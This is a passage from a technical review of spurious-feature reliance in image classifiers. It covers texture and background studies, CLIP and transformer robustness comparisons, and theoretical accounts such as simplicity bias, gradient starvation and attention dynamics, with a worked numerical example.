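| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, though both people and networks gave many such answers.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape 81% of the time, so the preference for texture came from the training pictures and not from the architecture alone. They also tested a network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top-5 accuracy was 70.0% when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted version. A network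 can evidently do quite well on ordinary ImageNet without piecing together an object's outline.

It's debatable whether texture is a spurious cue in these tests. An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, so it is a core feature by the definition used here, and relying on it does harm only where the texture is missing or distorted. Geirhos and colleagues found that the network trained on repainted pictures did better than the ordinary network on every distortion they tried except blurring. On undistorted ImageNet pictures it did worse, classifying 60.2% correctly compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network.

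### The dispute about the texture test

Style transfer repaints the entire picture, including the background, so the texture covers more pixels than the object does. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested the effect of this by turning the background of each conflict image white and then gradually fading the repainted background back in. The rate at which a ResNet-50 answered with the texture rose linearly with the amount of background restored. Some of the 77.9% therefore reflects how much texture the images contain.

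Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise two more objections in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The transferred "texture" also carries colours and fragments of outline, and the volunteers answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. The paper's broader objection is to the forced choice, because a network may choose the texture when the two cues conflict and still lose little accuracy when texture is removed from an ordinary photograph.

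They therefore weakened one feature at a time in 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to break up the overall outline. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up smaller parts, which they call local shape. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, this time with written category names. The table gives accuracy on the edited pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the unedited ones.

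| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. However, the basic ResNet-50's scores of 79.5 and 27.6 are not directly comparable, because the edits differ in strength. The researchers measured that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in place, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The shuffle also creates a grid of false edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and a stronger texture filter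 would presumably have lowered the network's score further.

Part of the disagreement is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture filled with bottles as a bottle texture, even though each bottle has a shape. A network that recognises small shapes wherever they occur would give "texture" answers in their test but count as relying on "local shape" in the later one. Both studies' results are consistent with a basic ResNet-50 that relies largely on small pieces of the image and needs the overall outline less than one might expect. The claim that such networks are texture-biased by nature now looks too strong, and the forced-choice percentages are a poor guide to how much accuracy on ordinary photographs depends on texture.

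Burgert and colleagues also found that the cues a classifier relies on vary with the type of image. For a ResNet-50 trained on medical images, removing colour generally reduced performance the most, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Removing texture reduced performance far more on aerial and satellite images than on everyday photographs.

### ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, carried out the equivalent experiment for backgrounds. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test pictures in each. A program cut out the objects, and the researchers pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. In the "Mixed-Same" version the new background comes from a picture of the same class, so a fish still gets a fish's background. In "Mixed-Rand" it comes from a class chosen at random. Both versions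 have the same pasted edges, so the difference in accuracy isolates the effect of the background:

$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{Mixed-Same}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{Mixed-Rand}}$$

A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the untouched pictures, 82.3% of the Mixed-Same pictures and 76.3% of the Mixed-Rand pictures. The background gap is the 6.0-point difference between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. Misleading backgrounds can't explain the 13.9-point drop from the untouched pictures to Mixed-Same, because the backgrounds in Mixed-Same suggest the right class. Without this control, the researchers would have attributed the whole drop of about 20 points to misleading backgrounds, more than three times the background gap.

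The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points for five networks trained on ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 points for five trained only on pictures from the nine classes. For ResNet-50, it was 6.0 points with ImageNet training and 14.3 with nine-class training. Xiao and colleagues tried to find out why training on all of ImageNet helps. Increasing the nine-class training data from a quarter of the basic set to four times its size hardly changed the gap. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced it by 2.3 points, to 13.3. Neither result explains the difference, and Xiao and colleagues leave the question open.

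More accurate networks generally had smaller background gaps, but they were also better at guessing the class from a picture with the object removed. These results are compatible because a network can get better at using the background to identify the class while depending on it less when an object is present.

Two other figures from this study look more alarming than the gap because they describe worst cases. The researchers searched through many backgrounds and, for 87.5% of the objects, found at least one that made the network answer with the background's class. The most misleading insect background made the network classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects, but most insect backgrounds had a much smaller effect.

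Xiao and colleagues also report that their network needed the background to classify about 35% of the pictures. They counted every picture that the network got right in its original form but wrong in the Mixed-Rand form. This comparison leaves out the Mixed-Same control, so the count includes pictures that the network got wrong because of rough edges. It also treats a background that suggests the wrong class as if it were no background, so 35% is probably too high.

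To test how well a classifier recognises an object by itself, one can paste the object onto a neutral background. A truly neutral background is hard to make, however, and even plain black is unlike anything in the training set. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) describes controls on three backgrounds (black, white and random noise with the statistics of natural images), which at least lets one check whether the choice of background matters.

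Finally, Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Mixed-Rand pictures, in which the background carries no information about the label. On the Mixed-Rand test, this network was 17.3 points more accurate than one trained on the original pictures. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the test versions that kept the object. It did somewhat worse on untouched photographs, where the background would have helped.

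### Animals in unusual places

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a dataset of 13,100 natural photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations. Each kind appears against a common background and a less common but plausible one, such as snow and grass for polar bears. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of the polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees.

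CounterAnimal compares photos of different animals of the same species, so it doesn't hold the object fixed as ImageNet-9 does. For example, a vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while a vulture in a tree has them folded and may be behind a branch. The researchers also used a CLIP model to choose the photos. They kept animals for which the model's accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds, then used the background with the highest accuracy for the easy set and the one with the lowest for the hard set. This selection partly explains that model's large gap of 30.2 points, so results for other models are more informative.

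| Model | Training data | Common background | Uncommon background | Gap | Errors on uncommon ÷ errors on common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
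| AlexNet | ImageNet | 59.6% | 39.2% | 20.3 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.7 |

(LAION-2B is a collection of about two billion pictures with captions from the web. DataComp-1B is smaller and more strictly filtered. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.)

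Wang and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models and cleaner training data reduce the effect, while more data of the same quality does little. Training CLIP ViT-B/16 on LAION-2B, which is five times the size of LAION-400M, lowered its gap only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also found gaps above five points for every CLIP model in the original study.

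The last column of the table is less encouraging about model size. A better model makes fewer errors on both kinds of background, which shrinks the gap in percentage points even if uncommon backgrounds remain as much of a handicap. From the smallest LAION-2B model in the table to the largest, errors stay 1.7 to 1.9 times as frequent on uncommon backgrounds as on common ones. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions hold under a different correction for overall accuracy, so the benefit of size depends on how it is measured.

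They also claim that networks trained on ImageNet are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP. The advantage is modest when the models compared are equally accurate on the common backgrounds, with ConvNeXt-L 1.6 points ahead of the DataComp-trained CLIP ViT-L/14 on the uncommon ones. AlexNet, which never saw CLIP's training data, has a gap of 20 points. Some advantage for other models was to be expected, because the researchers selected the pictures based on CLIP's failures.

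CLIP can do better on tests built on other cues. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to a mixture of cues, some discovered in CLIP and 50 already known from ImageNet. It was much worse with ambiguous class names ("crane" the bird or the machine) and with text in the image. Claims that one family of models is more robust than another should come with a description of how the researchers chose the cues.

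Wang and colleagues tested whether captions, which can mention the background separately, make CLIP rely on it less. They fine-tuned CLIP on nine kinds of object, each of which appeared mostly on one colour. Captions that named the colour as well as the object gave no real protection when the colours changed, and CLIP's own training method did no better than ordinary training on labels.

### How much of the gap comes from the background

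In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) dispute that CounterAnimal measures reliance on backgrounds. To find which regions of a picture influenced the answer, they grouped its patches by similarity, blocked all attention to one group at a time, and recorded how far the picture's similarity to the class text fell. They called an error background-driven if the influential regions lay mainly outside the animal.

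CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the pictures with common backgrounds and 46.6% of those with uncommon ones. Only 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors, respectively, counted as background-driven, or 2.0% and 3.4% of the pictures in each set. Background-driven errors therefore account for about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the two error rates. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

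This is a serious objection, but the method probably undercounts cases where the background determines the answer. When a model gives jaguar and cheetah similar scores, most of the influence may come from the animal, while the grass behind it determines which one the model picks. Agarwal and colleagues would call that a confusion between similar animals, although swapping the background would change the answer.

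The Waterbirds dataset shows both waterbirds and landbirds on land and water backgrounds, so it can test whether CLIP loses accuracy only because one background makes birds harder to see. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, compared with 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. Accuracy falls for both kinds of bird on the other kind's background, so visibility can't be the whole explanation. CLIP does rely on backgrounds, even if results on CounterAnimal overstate how much.

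Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR, a test in which an image-editing model placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. CLIP ViT-B/16 lost 23.8 points on average compared with the original photographs. A few classes lost almost nothing and others more than 50 points. COVAR has no control equivalent to Mixed-Same, so nobody knows how much of the loss comes from the editing model damaging the objects.

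The share of background-driven errors rose when the researchers shrank the object, from 15.6% to 33.9% for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16. This makes sense, because a small object offers less evidence of its own. Larger models didn't reliably have a lower share. Among models trained on LAION-2B, it was 16.9% for ViT-L/14, 16.4% for ViT-H/14 and 17.8% for ViT-bigG. Agarwal and colleagues write that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on backgrounds. Their figures support this for the DataComp models, but of OpenAI's models, the one with larger patches had the lower share (14.0% against 15.6%) except when the objects were small.

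### Transformers and convolutional networks

A transformer can combine information from anywhere in the picture in its first layer, whereas a convolutional network starts from small neighbourhoods. Attention could therefore make a model more likely to pick up the background, or better at finding the object. In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues compared transformers with BiT models, which are convolutional networks based on ResNets. They took models already pretrained on ImageNet-1k (1.3 million pictures) or ImageNet-21k (12.8 million) and fine-tuned them on Waterbirds with standard training.

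| Model | Parameters | Worst group, 21k | Worst group, 1k | Consistency, 21k | Consistency, 1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B / DeiT-B | 86.1M | 89.3% | 44.6% | 93.9% | 71.9% |
| ViT-S / DeiT-S | 21.8M | 85.5% | 46.7% | 93.3% | 74.3% |
| ViT-Ti / DeiT-Ti | 5.6M | 71.7% | 41.8% | 77.6% | 71.1% |
| BiT R50x3 | 211M | 80.5% | 60.3% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| BiT R101x1 | 42.5M | 77.5% | 64.9% | 92.2% | 80.8% |
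| BiT R50x1 | 23.5M | 75.1% | 63.5% | 88.9% | 78.7% |

(The DeiT models are the transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Consistency is the score in the background-swap test.)

The small transformer beats the convolutional network of similar size by about ten points in the worst group with the larger pretraining set, but loses by about 17 points with the smaller one. The same transformer architecture produces both the best and nearly the worst results in the table, so attention by itself neither causes nor prevents reliance on spurious cues.

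Pretraining appears to improve the transformers greatly, by almost 45 points for the largest. But DeiT's training also used different image augmentation, so the amount of data may not explain the whole gain. The BiT pairs are a fairer comparison, and they gain between 12 and 20 points, though ImageNet-21k also has far more classes, so the amount of data isn't the only difference there either.

Ghosal and colleagues' background swap tests reliance on the background more directly than worst-group accuracy does, and it shows a much smaller gap between convolutional networks and transformers. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the best convolutional network was one point behind the best transformer on the swap and nearly nine points behind in worst-group accuracy.

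The result for faces was similar but weaker. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned the models pretrained on ImageNet-21k to recognise grey hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Men made up 3,208 of the 4,010 grey-haired people in the training set. ViT-B reached 94.1% accuracy in the worst group and the largest BiT model 89.8%. The smallest transformer reached 88.6%, in the same range as the convolutional networks.

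The transformers also learned more from the few counterexamples. As the researchers removed more of the waterbirds on land from the training set, ViT-S and the smallest BiT model both got worse, but ViT-S declined more slowly. The BiT model was close to guessing once 90% of these pictures were gone. The average accuracy of ViT-S stopped improving after about 30 passes through the data, but its accuracy on the counterexamples kept rising until about the 50th pass.

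Ghosal and colleagues also showed the models land and water scenes without birds and measured how well the models' confidence distinguished these from real bird pictures. The AUC was 91.0% for ViT-B and 59.0% for the largest BiT model, a convolutional network whose confidence barely distinguished the two.

Ghosal and colleagues tested what attention contributes by preventing each patch in a fine-tuned ViT-B from attending to patches beyond a certain distance, while the class token could still attend to all of them. Worst-group accuracy and consistency fell steadily as they reduced this distance, and at a distance of two the model misclassified every image in the smallest group. They conclude that long-range attention makes the model more robust.

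That conclusion goes too far, because they imposed the restriction only after training. The model had learned to work with long-range attention, so removing it damages the model whether or not attention is good for robustness in general. Recognising a bird may require combining distant patches, while a single patch of water may be enough to recognise a lake. The damage would then destroy the core feature and leave the cue intact. A fairer test would train a transformer with short-range attention from the beginning. Such a model might do reasonably well, since the BiT models build everything from small neighbourhoods and still reach 75% to 81%.

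Later results also suggest that training matters more than architecture. In the shuffling test by Burgert and colleagues, a modern training recipe raised the ResNet-50's score from 27.6 to 61.8, close to the ViT's 63.6. ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, had the smallest gaps among the ImageNet-trained networks that Wang and colleagues tested on CounterAnimal.

### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model gives text answers to questions about images. It usually has an image encoder, often taken from CLIP, that passes its output to a language model along with the question. The language model could in principle correct for a misleading background, since it has learned from text that polar bears can stand on grass. But it receives the image only through the encoder. If the encoder has mixed the background into its representation of the animal, the language model may be unable to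 separate them.

Wang and colleagues tested two such models on CounterAnimal, with 20 possible names per picture. MiniGPT4's accuracy fell from 48.0% on common backgrounds to 39.7% on uncommon ones, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%. These drops of 8 and 10 points are smaller than those of most CLIP models, but both models had low accuracy to begin with, so the relative drops were 17% and 25%. A direct comparison with CLIP is unreliable because the CLIP figures they report for the 20-name test are identical to those for the 1,000-name test, which is almost certainly an error.

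Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, searched for such cues automatically, using GPT-4 and programs that can detect arbitrary objects in a picture. They report that multimodal models recognised objects less accurately when the associated cues were missing. They also found that when the object was absent, the presence of the cue made the models more than ten times as likely to report seeing it. These models could have answered that the object was absent, unlike a classifier that must choose between waterbird and landbird.

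The effect therefore persisted in multimodal models tested up to 2025. MiniGPT4 and LLaVA-1.5 date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, which are far more capable. Higher accuracy alone wouldn't show that newer systems have stopped relying on backgrounds, because even as accuracy rose among the CLIP models, errors remained nearly twice as common on unusual backgrounds as on usual ones.

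## Why training favours a cue and draws attention to its patches

When an object is too small or blurred to identify, the background adds information that a classifier should use to minimise its training error. This does not explain Waterbirds well, because the bird is usually in plain view and is enough to determine the label. Theorists have proposed several reasons why training would still favour the cue. Most of their proofs concern much simpler models than those used in practice, so their relevance to a real classifier depends on whether their assumptions hold for it.

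### Simple features first

Networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error fastest. One explanation of spurious cues is that this procedure finds simple rules before complicated ones, and then little error remains to drive further learning. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made this idea precise by measuring a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A feature that is high for one class and low for the other needs one cut, while a feature along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

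Their theorem concerns data with $d$ coordinates. One threshold on the first coordinate separates the classes perfectly, two thresholds on the second do the same, and the remaining coordinates are noise. The network has one hidden layer of $k$ units. After a fixed number of gradient steps, its weights on the first coordinate are close to $2/\sqrt{k}$ in size. Its weights on the second are at most of order $1/(\sqrt{dk}\,\log d)$, so they have hardly moved from their random starting values. For large $d$, the network classifies new data almost perfectly, and its predictions barely depend on the second coordinate. The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks or long training.

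Shah and colleagues tested deeper networks on pictures that stack a handwritten digit on a photograph. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. Shuffling the photographs between pictures didn't change the networks' answers, but when the digits were shuffled, the networks did no better than guessing. Yet one of these networks, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy using the photographs alone.

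In another experiment, the simple feature could predict the label for only 95% of examples, while each of several complicated features could predict it for all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new data. After the researchers removed that feature, networks of the same kind learned the complicated ones and reached 100%.

These results show that gradient descent can pass over a better feature that the network is able to learn. Shah and colleagues hypothesised, but did not measure, that spurious cues in photographs are simpler than core features. The stronger claim that a network uses only the simplest feature doesn't fit the results on Waterbirds. The first published ResNet-50 on that dataset classified 60% of the images in its worst group correctly, while a network that used only the background would have got none of them right. Retraining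 experiments also show that networks learn core features alongside the cue.

Later work has extended the theory. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial datasets because there was no general definition of a feature. They define features for networks with one hidden layer and establish the bias in those networks. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm even in balanced data without an obvious shortcut, if one group's images are more complex for the model than another's.

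### Gradient starvation

Another explanation starts from the penalty that most classifiers minimise. Let $m$ be the *margin* of a training image, meaning the classifier's score for the true label, which is positive when the answer is right. With two classes the usual penalty is the logistic loss, $\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$. Its slope determines how strongly the image pulls on the parameters:

$$r(m) = -\ell'(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

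An image's pull on the network falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.018 at a margin of 4. Once the network has used the lake to reach a margin of 4 on most waterbird pictures, those pictures exert less than 4% of their original pull, even though the network could still learn about bills and feet from them. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for cases where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one.

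*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turns this into a theorem. It treats a network so wide that its output stays close to a linear function of its parameters, and defines features as the main independent directions in which the training data can move that output. Each feature $i$ has a strength $s_i$, and $z_j^*$ is the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

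The theorem states that if two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the training examples, strengthening one makes the network respond less to the other. The proof covers two classes and relies on approximations that hold when the overlap is small.

In a two-dimensional example from the same paper, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates when no straight line could separate the two classes. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, and the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor the usual forms of regularisation changed that.

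If starvation is the cause, a penalty that stops the scores from growing should help, because images the model already classifies confidently would keep influencing its training. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 with such a penalty on the hair-colour task in CelebA. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This fits the theory, but they used a modified penalty with four adjustable settings, and limiting the scores may also help for other reasons.

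Their experiment with coloured digits is weaker evidence. Colour agreed with the label for 80% to 90% of the training pictures, while a quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of the labels. Standard training reached only 23.7% accuracy on a test set with the colours reversed. But colour was the better predictor in the training set, so anyone who had only that data would have relied mainly on colour, even without starvation.

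Gradient starvation affects only the images that the cue classifies correctly. Suppose the background gives the 1,057 waterbirds on water a margin of 4 and the 56 waterbirds on land a margin of −4. Under logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.018 for each image on water and 0.982 for each image on land, for totals of about 19 and 55. The waterbirds on land now contribute more in total, so the network must change to fit them, either by learning features of the birds or by memorising the 56 images.

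### Memorising the exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, explain why training may favour memorising. A model with enough parameters can fit its training set in many ways. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the separating classifier with the smallest weights for a given margin. Sagawa and colleagues study such a classifier whose inputs are a core feature, a cue and many noise coordinates. Each training image has its own pattern of noise, so the classifier can memorise an image by putting weight on that pattern, but each memorised image makes the weights larger.

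Let $n$ be the number of training images and $n_{min}$ the number on which the cue points to the wrong label. With positive constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, they show that the squared size of the weights satisfies

$$\|w_{cue}\|^2 \le c_1 + c_2\, n_{min} \qquad\qquad \|w_{core}\|^2 \ge c_3\, n$$

The left-hand bound holds for some classifier that uses the cue and memorises the exceptions. The right-hand bound holds for every classifier that ignores the cue, because the core feature is noisy and leaves a fixed share of *all* the images to memorise. When exceptions are rare enough, using the cue requires less memorisation. In Waterbirds, the background points to the wrong label for 240 of the 4,795 training images. If classifying by the bird left the network many more than 240 images to memorise, the same reasoning would favour the background.

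The formal theorem applies only under more extreme conditions, where exceptions make up less than one image in 2,000 and the cue is almost free of noise. A sufficiently large model then misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group, while a model without the noise coordinates misclassifies less than a quarter of it. Waterbirds, with one exception in 20, is far from meeting these conditions. But in simulations with one exception in ten, the worst-group error still rose from 28.5% for the best small model to about 55% for very large ones.

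Sagawa and colleagues also varied model size on real images while giving the four groups equal total weight in the loss. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while wide networks that fitted every training image had more than 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on random combinations of a pretrained network's features. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, but models large enough to fit every training image had at least 42.4%.

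Discarding images worked better than reweighting them. When the researchers cut every CelebA group to the size of the smallest, a large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The theory predicts this difference because reweighting doesn't change which classifier has the smallest weights, while discarding majority images leaves fewer images that a classifier based on the core feature would have to memorise.

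These experiments don't show that larger models are always worse. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size. Ghosal and colleagues, who used standard training, found that the larger of their transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k did better on the worst group. Good pretraining may help a model recognise the bird more reliably, leaving it less to memorise.

### When the core feature is perfect

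The memorisation argument holds only if the core feature is noisy. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked whether training would still favour the cue if a linear rule could predict the label perfectly from the core feature. In the simplest case, the core feature equals the label (+1 or −1) and the cue agrees with it in a share $p$ of the images. The data then consist of four points at the corners of a rectangle. The classifier with the largest margin separates them using the core feature alone, however large $p$ is, so something else must explain why real classifiers rely on the cue.

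Nagarajan and colleagues found two causes. The first comes from the variety of real images. On handwritten digits and small photographs, they observed that a linear classifier needs larger weights to separate more images with the same margin, perhaps because a larger collection contains more difficult cases. Let $\|w_{all}\|$ be the size of the weights needed to separate all the training images by the core features alone, and $\|w_{min}\|$ the size needed for the exceptions alone. There are few exceptions, so $\|w_{min}\|$ is much smaller. The classifier can save weight by using the cue for the majority and small core weights for the exceptions. If the cue takes the values +1 and −1, its weight in the largest-margin classifier satisfies

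$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{min}\|}{\|w_{all}\|}} \;\le\; w_{cue} \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{all}\|}{\|w_{min}\|} - 1$$

If the ratio $\|w_{min}\|/\|w_{all}\|$ is 1/16, the cue's weight is at least 0.5. Reversing the cue in a majority image then lowers the score by at least 1, which removes the entire margin of an image that only just met the required 1. If the ratio is 1, the upper bound on the weight is zero, so the classifier does not use the cue.

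The second cause is that training stops after a finite time. At the start, every image contributes equally to the gradient, so the first step changes each weight in proportion to how well its feature agrees with the label on average. For the four points, with $p$ = 95% and a cue of the same size as the core feature, the core weight gains 1 unit and the cue's weight gains 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Later steps correct this very slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio of the cue's contribution to the score to the core feature's shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. At that rate, the ratio at $t$ = 1,000 does not halve until $t$ = 1,000,000.

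To isolate this second cause in neural networks, they made a balanced dataset in which every picture appeared once with each value of the cue. They then duplicated the pictures in which the cue agreed with the label until these outnumbered the rest by ten to one. Duplicates don't affect which classifier has the largest margin, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the cue.

The proofs are for linear classifiers, and Nagarajan and colleagues stress that no single mechanism explains every failure. But in all these accounts, the number of counterexamples matters. None of them covers attention, though in a transformer, training also determines which patches the classifier uses.

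### How a patch gains attention

Consider a single head whose output is one number, positive for "waterbird" and negative for "landbird". Patch $i$ has a score $s_i$ and a value $v_i$, and softmax turns the scores into the attention weights $a_i$. The output is the weighted average of the values:

$$f = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Raising $s_i$ increases $a_i$ and takes weight from all the other patches in proportion to what they have. In symbols, $\partial a_j/\partial s_i = a_j(\delta_{ij} - a_i)$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The effect on the output is therefore

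$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_i} = \sum_j v_j\, a_j(\delta_{ij} - a_i) = a_i v_i - a_i f = a_i (v_i - f)$$

Let the true label $y$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, so that the margin is $m = yf$. Gradient descent on the logistic loss changes the score in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i} = r(m)\, a_i\,(y v_i - y f)$$

A patch gains attention when its value supports the right answer more than the current average does. A patch showing a duck's bill can therefore support "waterbird" in every picture and still lose attention to a patch of lake that supports it more strongly. Because $a_i$ multiplies the whole expression, a patch with almost no attention can hardly gain any, even if its value strongly supports the right answer.

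### A worked example

Suppose each image has two patches, an object patch and a cue patch. The object patch has a value of 0.5 towards the true label. The cue patch has a value of 1 towards that label when the cue agrees with it and −1 when it doesn't. Attention starts equally split between the two patches, the values stay fixed, and each kind of patch has the same score in every image.

When the cue agrees, the margin is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1 = 0.75. The image pulls with $r(0.75)$ = 0.321, and the cue patch lies 0.25 above the average, so its score receives a push of 0.321 × ½ × 0.25 = 0.0401. When the cue disagrees, the margin is ½ × 0.5 − ½ × 1 = −0.25. The image pulls with $r(-0.25)$ = 0.562, and the cue patch lies 0.75 below the average, which gives a push of −0.2108. If the cue agrees in a share $p$ of the images, the average push is

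$$g(p) = 0.0401\,p - 0.2108\,(1-p)$$

At 95% agreement, the two terms give a net value of +0.0276, so attention moves to the cue. At 80%, the net value is −0.0101, so attention moves to the object. The terms balance at 84.0%. One exception outweighs about five ordinary images because its cue patch is three times as far from the average and the head misclassifies it, which makes its effect 1.75 times as large.

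We can check these figures without the derivative. Raising the cue's score by 0.1 increases its attention weight from 0.5 to 0.525. At 95% agreement, the average loss falls from 0.4088 to 0.4061, close to the predicted drop of 0.0028. At 80% agreement, it rises from 0.4747 to 0.4757, as predicted.

If training continues, attention settles where the average push reaches zero, or goes entirely to one patch if it never does.

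| Agreement between cue and label | First push on the cue's score | Final attention on the cue | Images in which the cue disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.0352 | 0% | correct |
| 80% | −0.0101 | 24% | correct |
| 85% | +0.0025 | 58% | wrong |
| 95% | +0.0276 | 100% | wrong |

In the last row the head reaches 95% training accuracy, although it could have reached 100% by reading only the object patch. Training still favours the cue because the logistic loss keeps falling as correct answers become more confident. With all attention on the object, every image has a margin of 0.5 and the average loss is 0.474. With all attention on the cue, most images have a margin of 1, and the average loss is 0.363 even with the errors included.

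### What the example leaves out

The 84% threshold depends on the chosen values and has no significance for real networks. If the object patch had a value of 1, the cue patch could never beat it, and even one exception in the training set would move attention to the object.

In a real network the values change too. The output depends on $v_i$ in proportion to $a_i$, so the value of a patch that has lost attention also improves slowly, and an early lead for the cue can reinforce itself. With one head and unlimited training, growth in the values would eventually favour the object, because larger values make predictions from the object patch more confident without causing errors, but increase the loss on images where the cue is wrong. The logarithmic rates in the linear case suggest that this can take a very long time.

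A vision transformer also has many heads, 144 in ViT-Base. One can attend to the lake while another attends to the bird, and training on the exceptions keeps adjusting the weights until the heads together classify them correctly. The model can therefore be right even if a head has moved to the cue. After the first layer, a head's query depends on the image, so the score of a lake patch can change with the bird in front of it. A head can also get information about the lake from the token at the bird's position. Only measurements on trained models can show how heads divide their attention.

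### What theorists have proved about attention

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, analyse almost the same head as the worked example. They train the query while keeping the values fixed, and score each token by $\gamma_t = y\,v_t$, its support for the training label. They limit the query's length and find the query that minimises the training loss. As the limit grows without bound, the direction of this query approaches the one that separates each image's highest-scoring token from all its other tokens by the largest margin, and the head's attention concentrates on that token. Gradient descent may instead settle on tokens that outscore only their close competitors.

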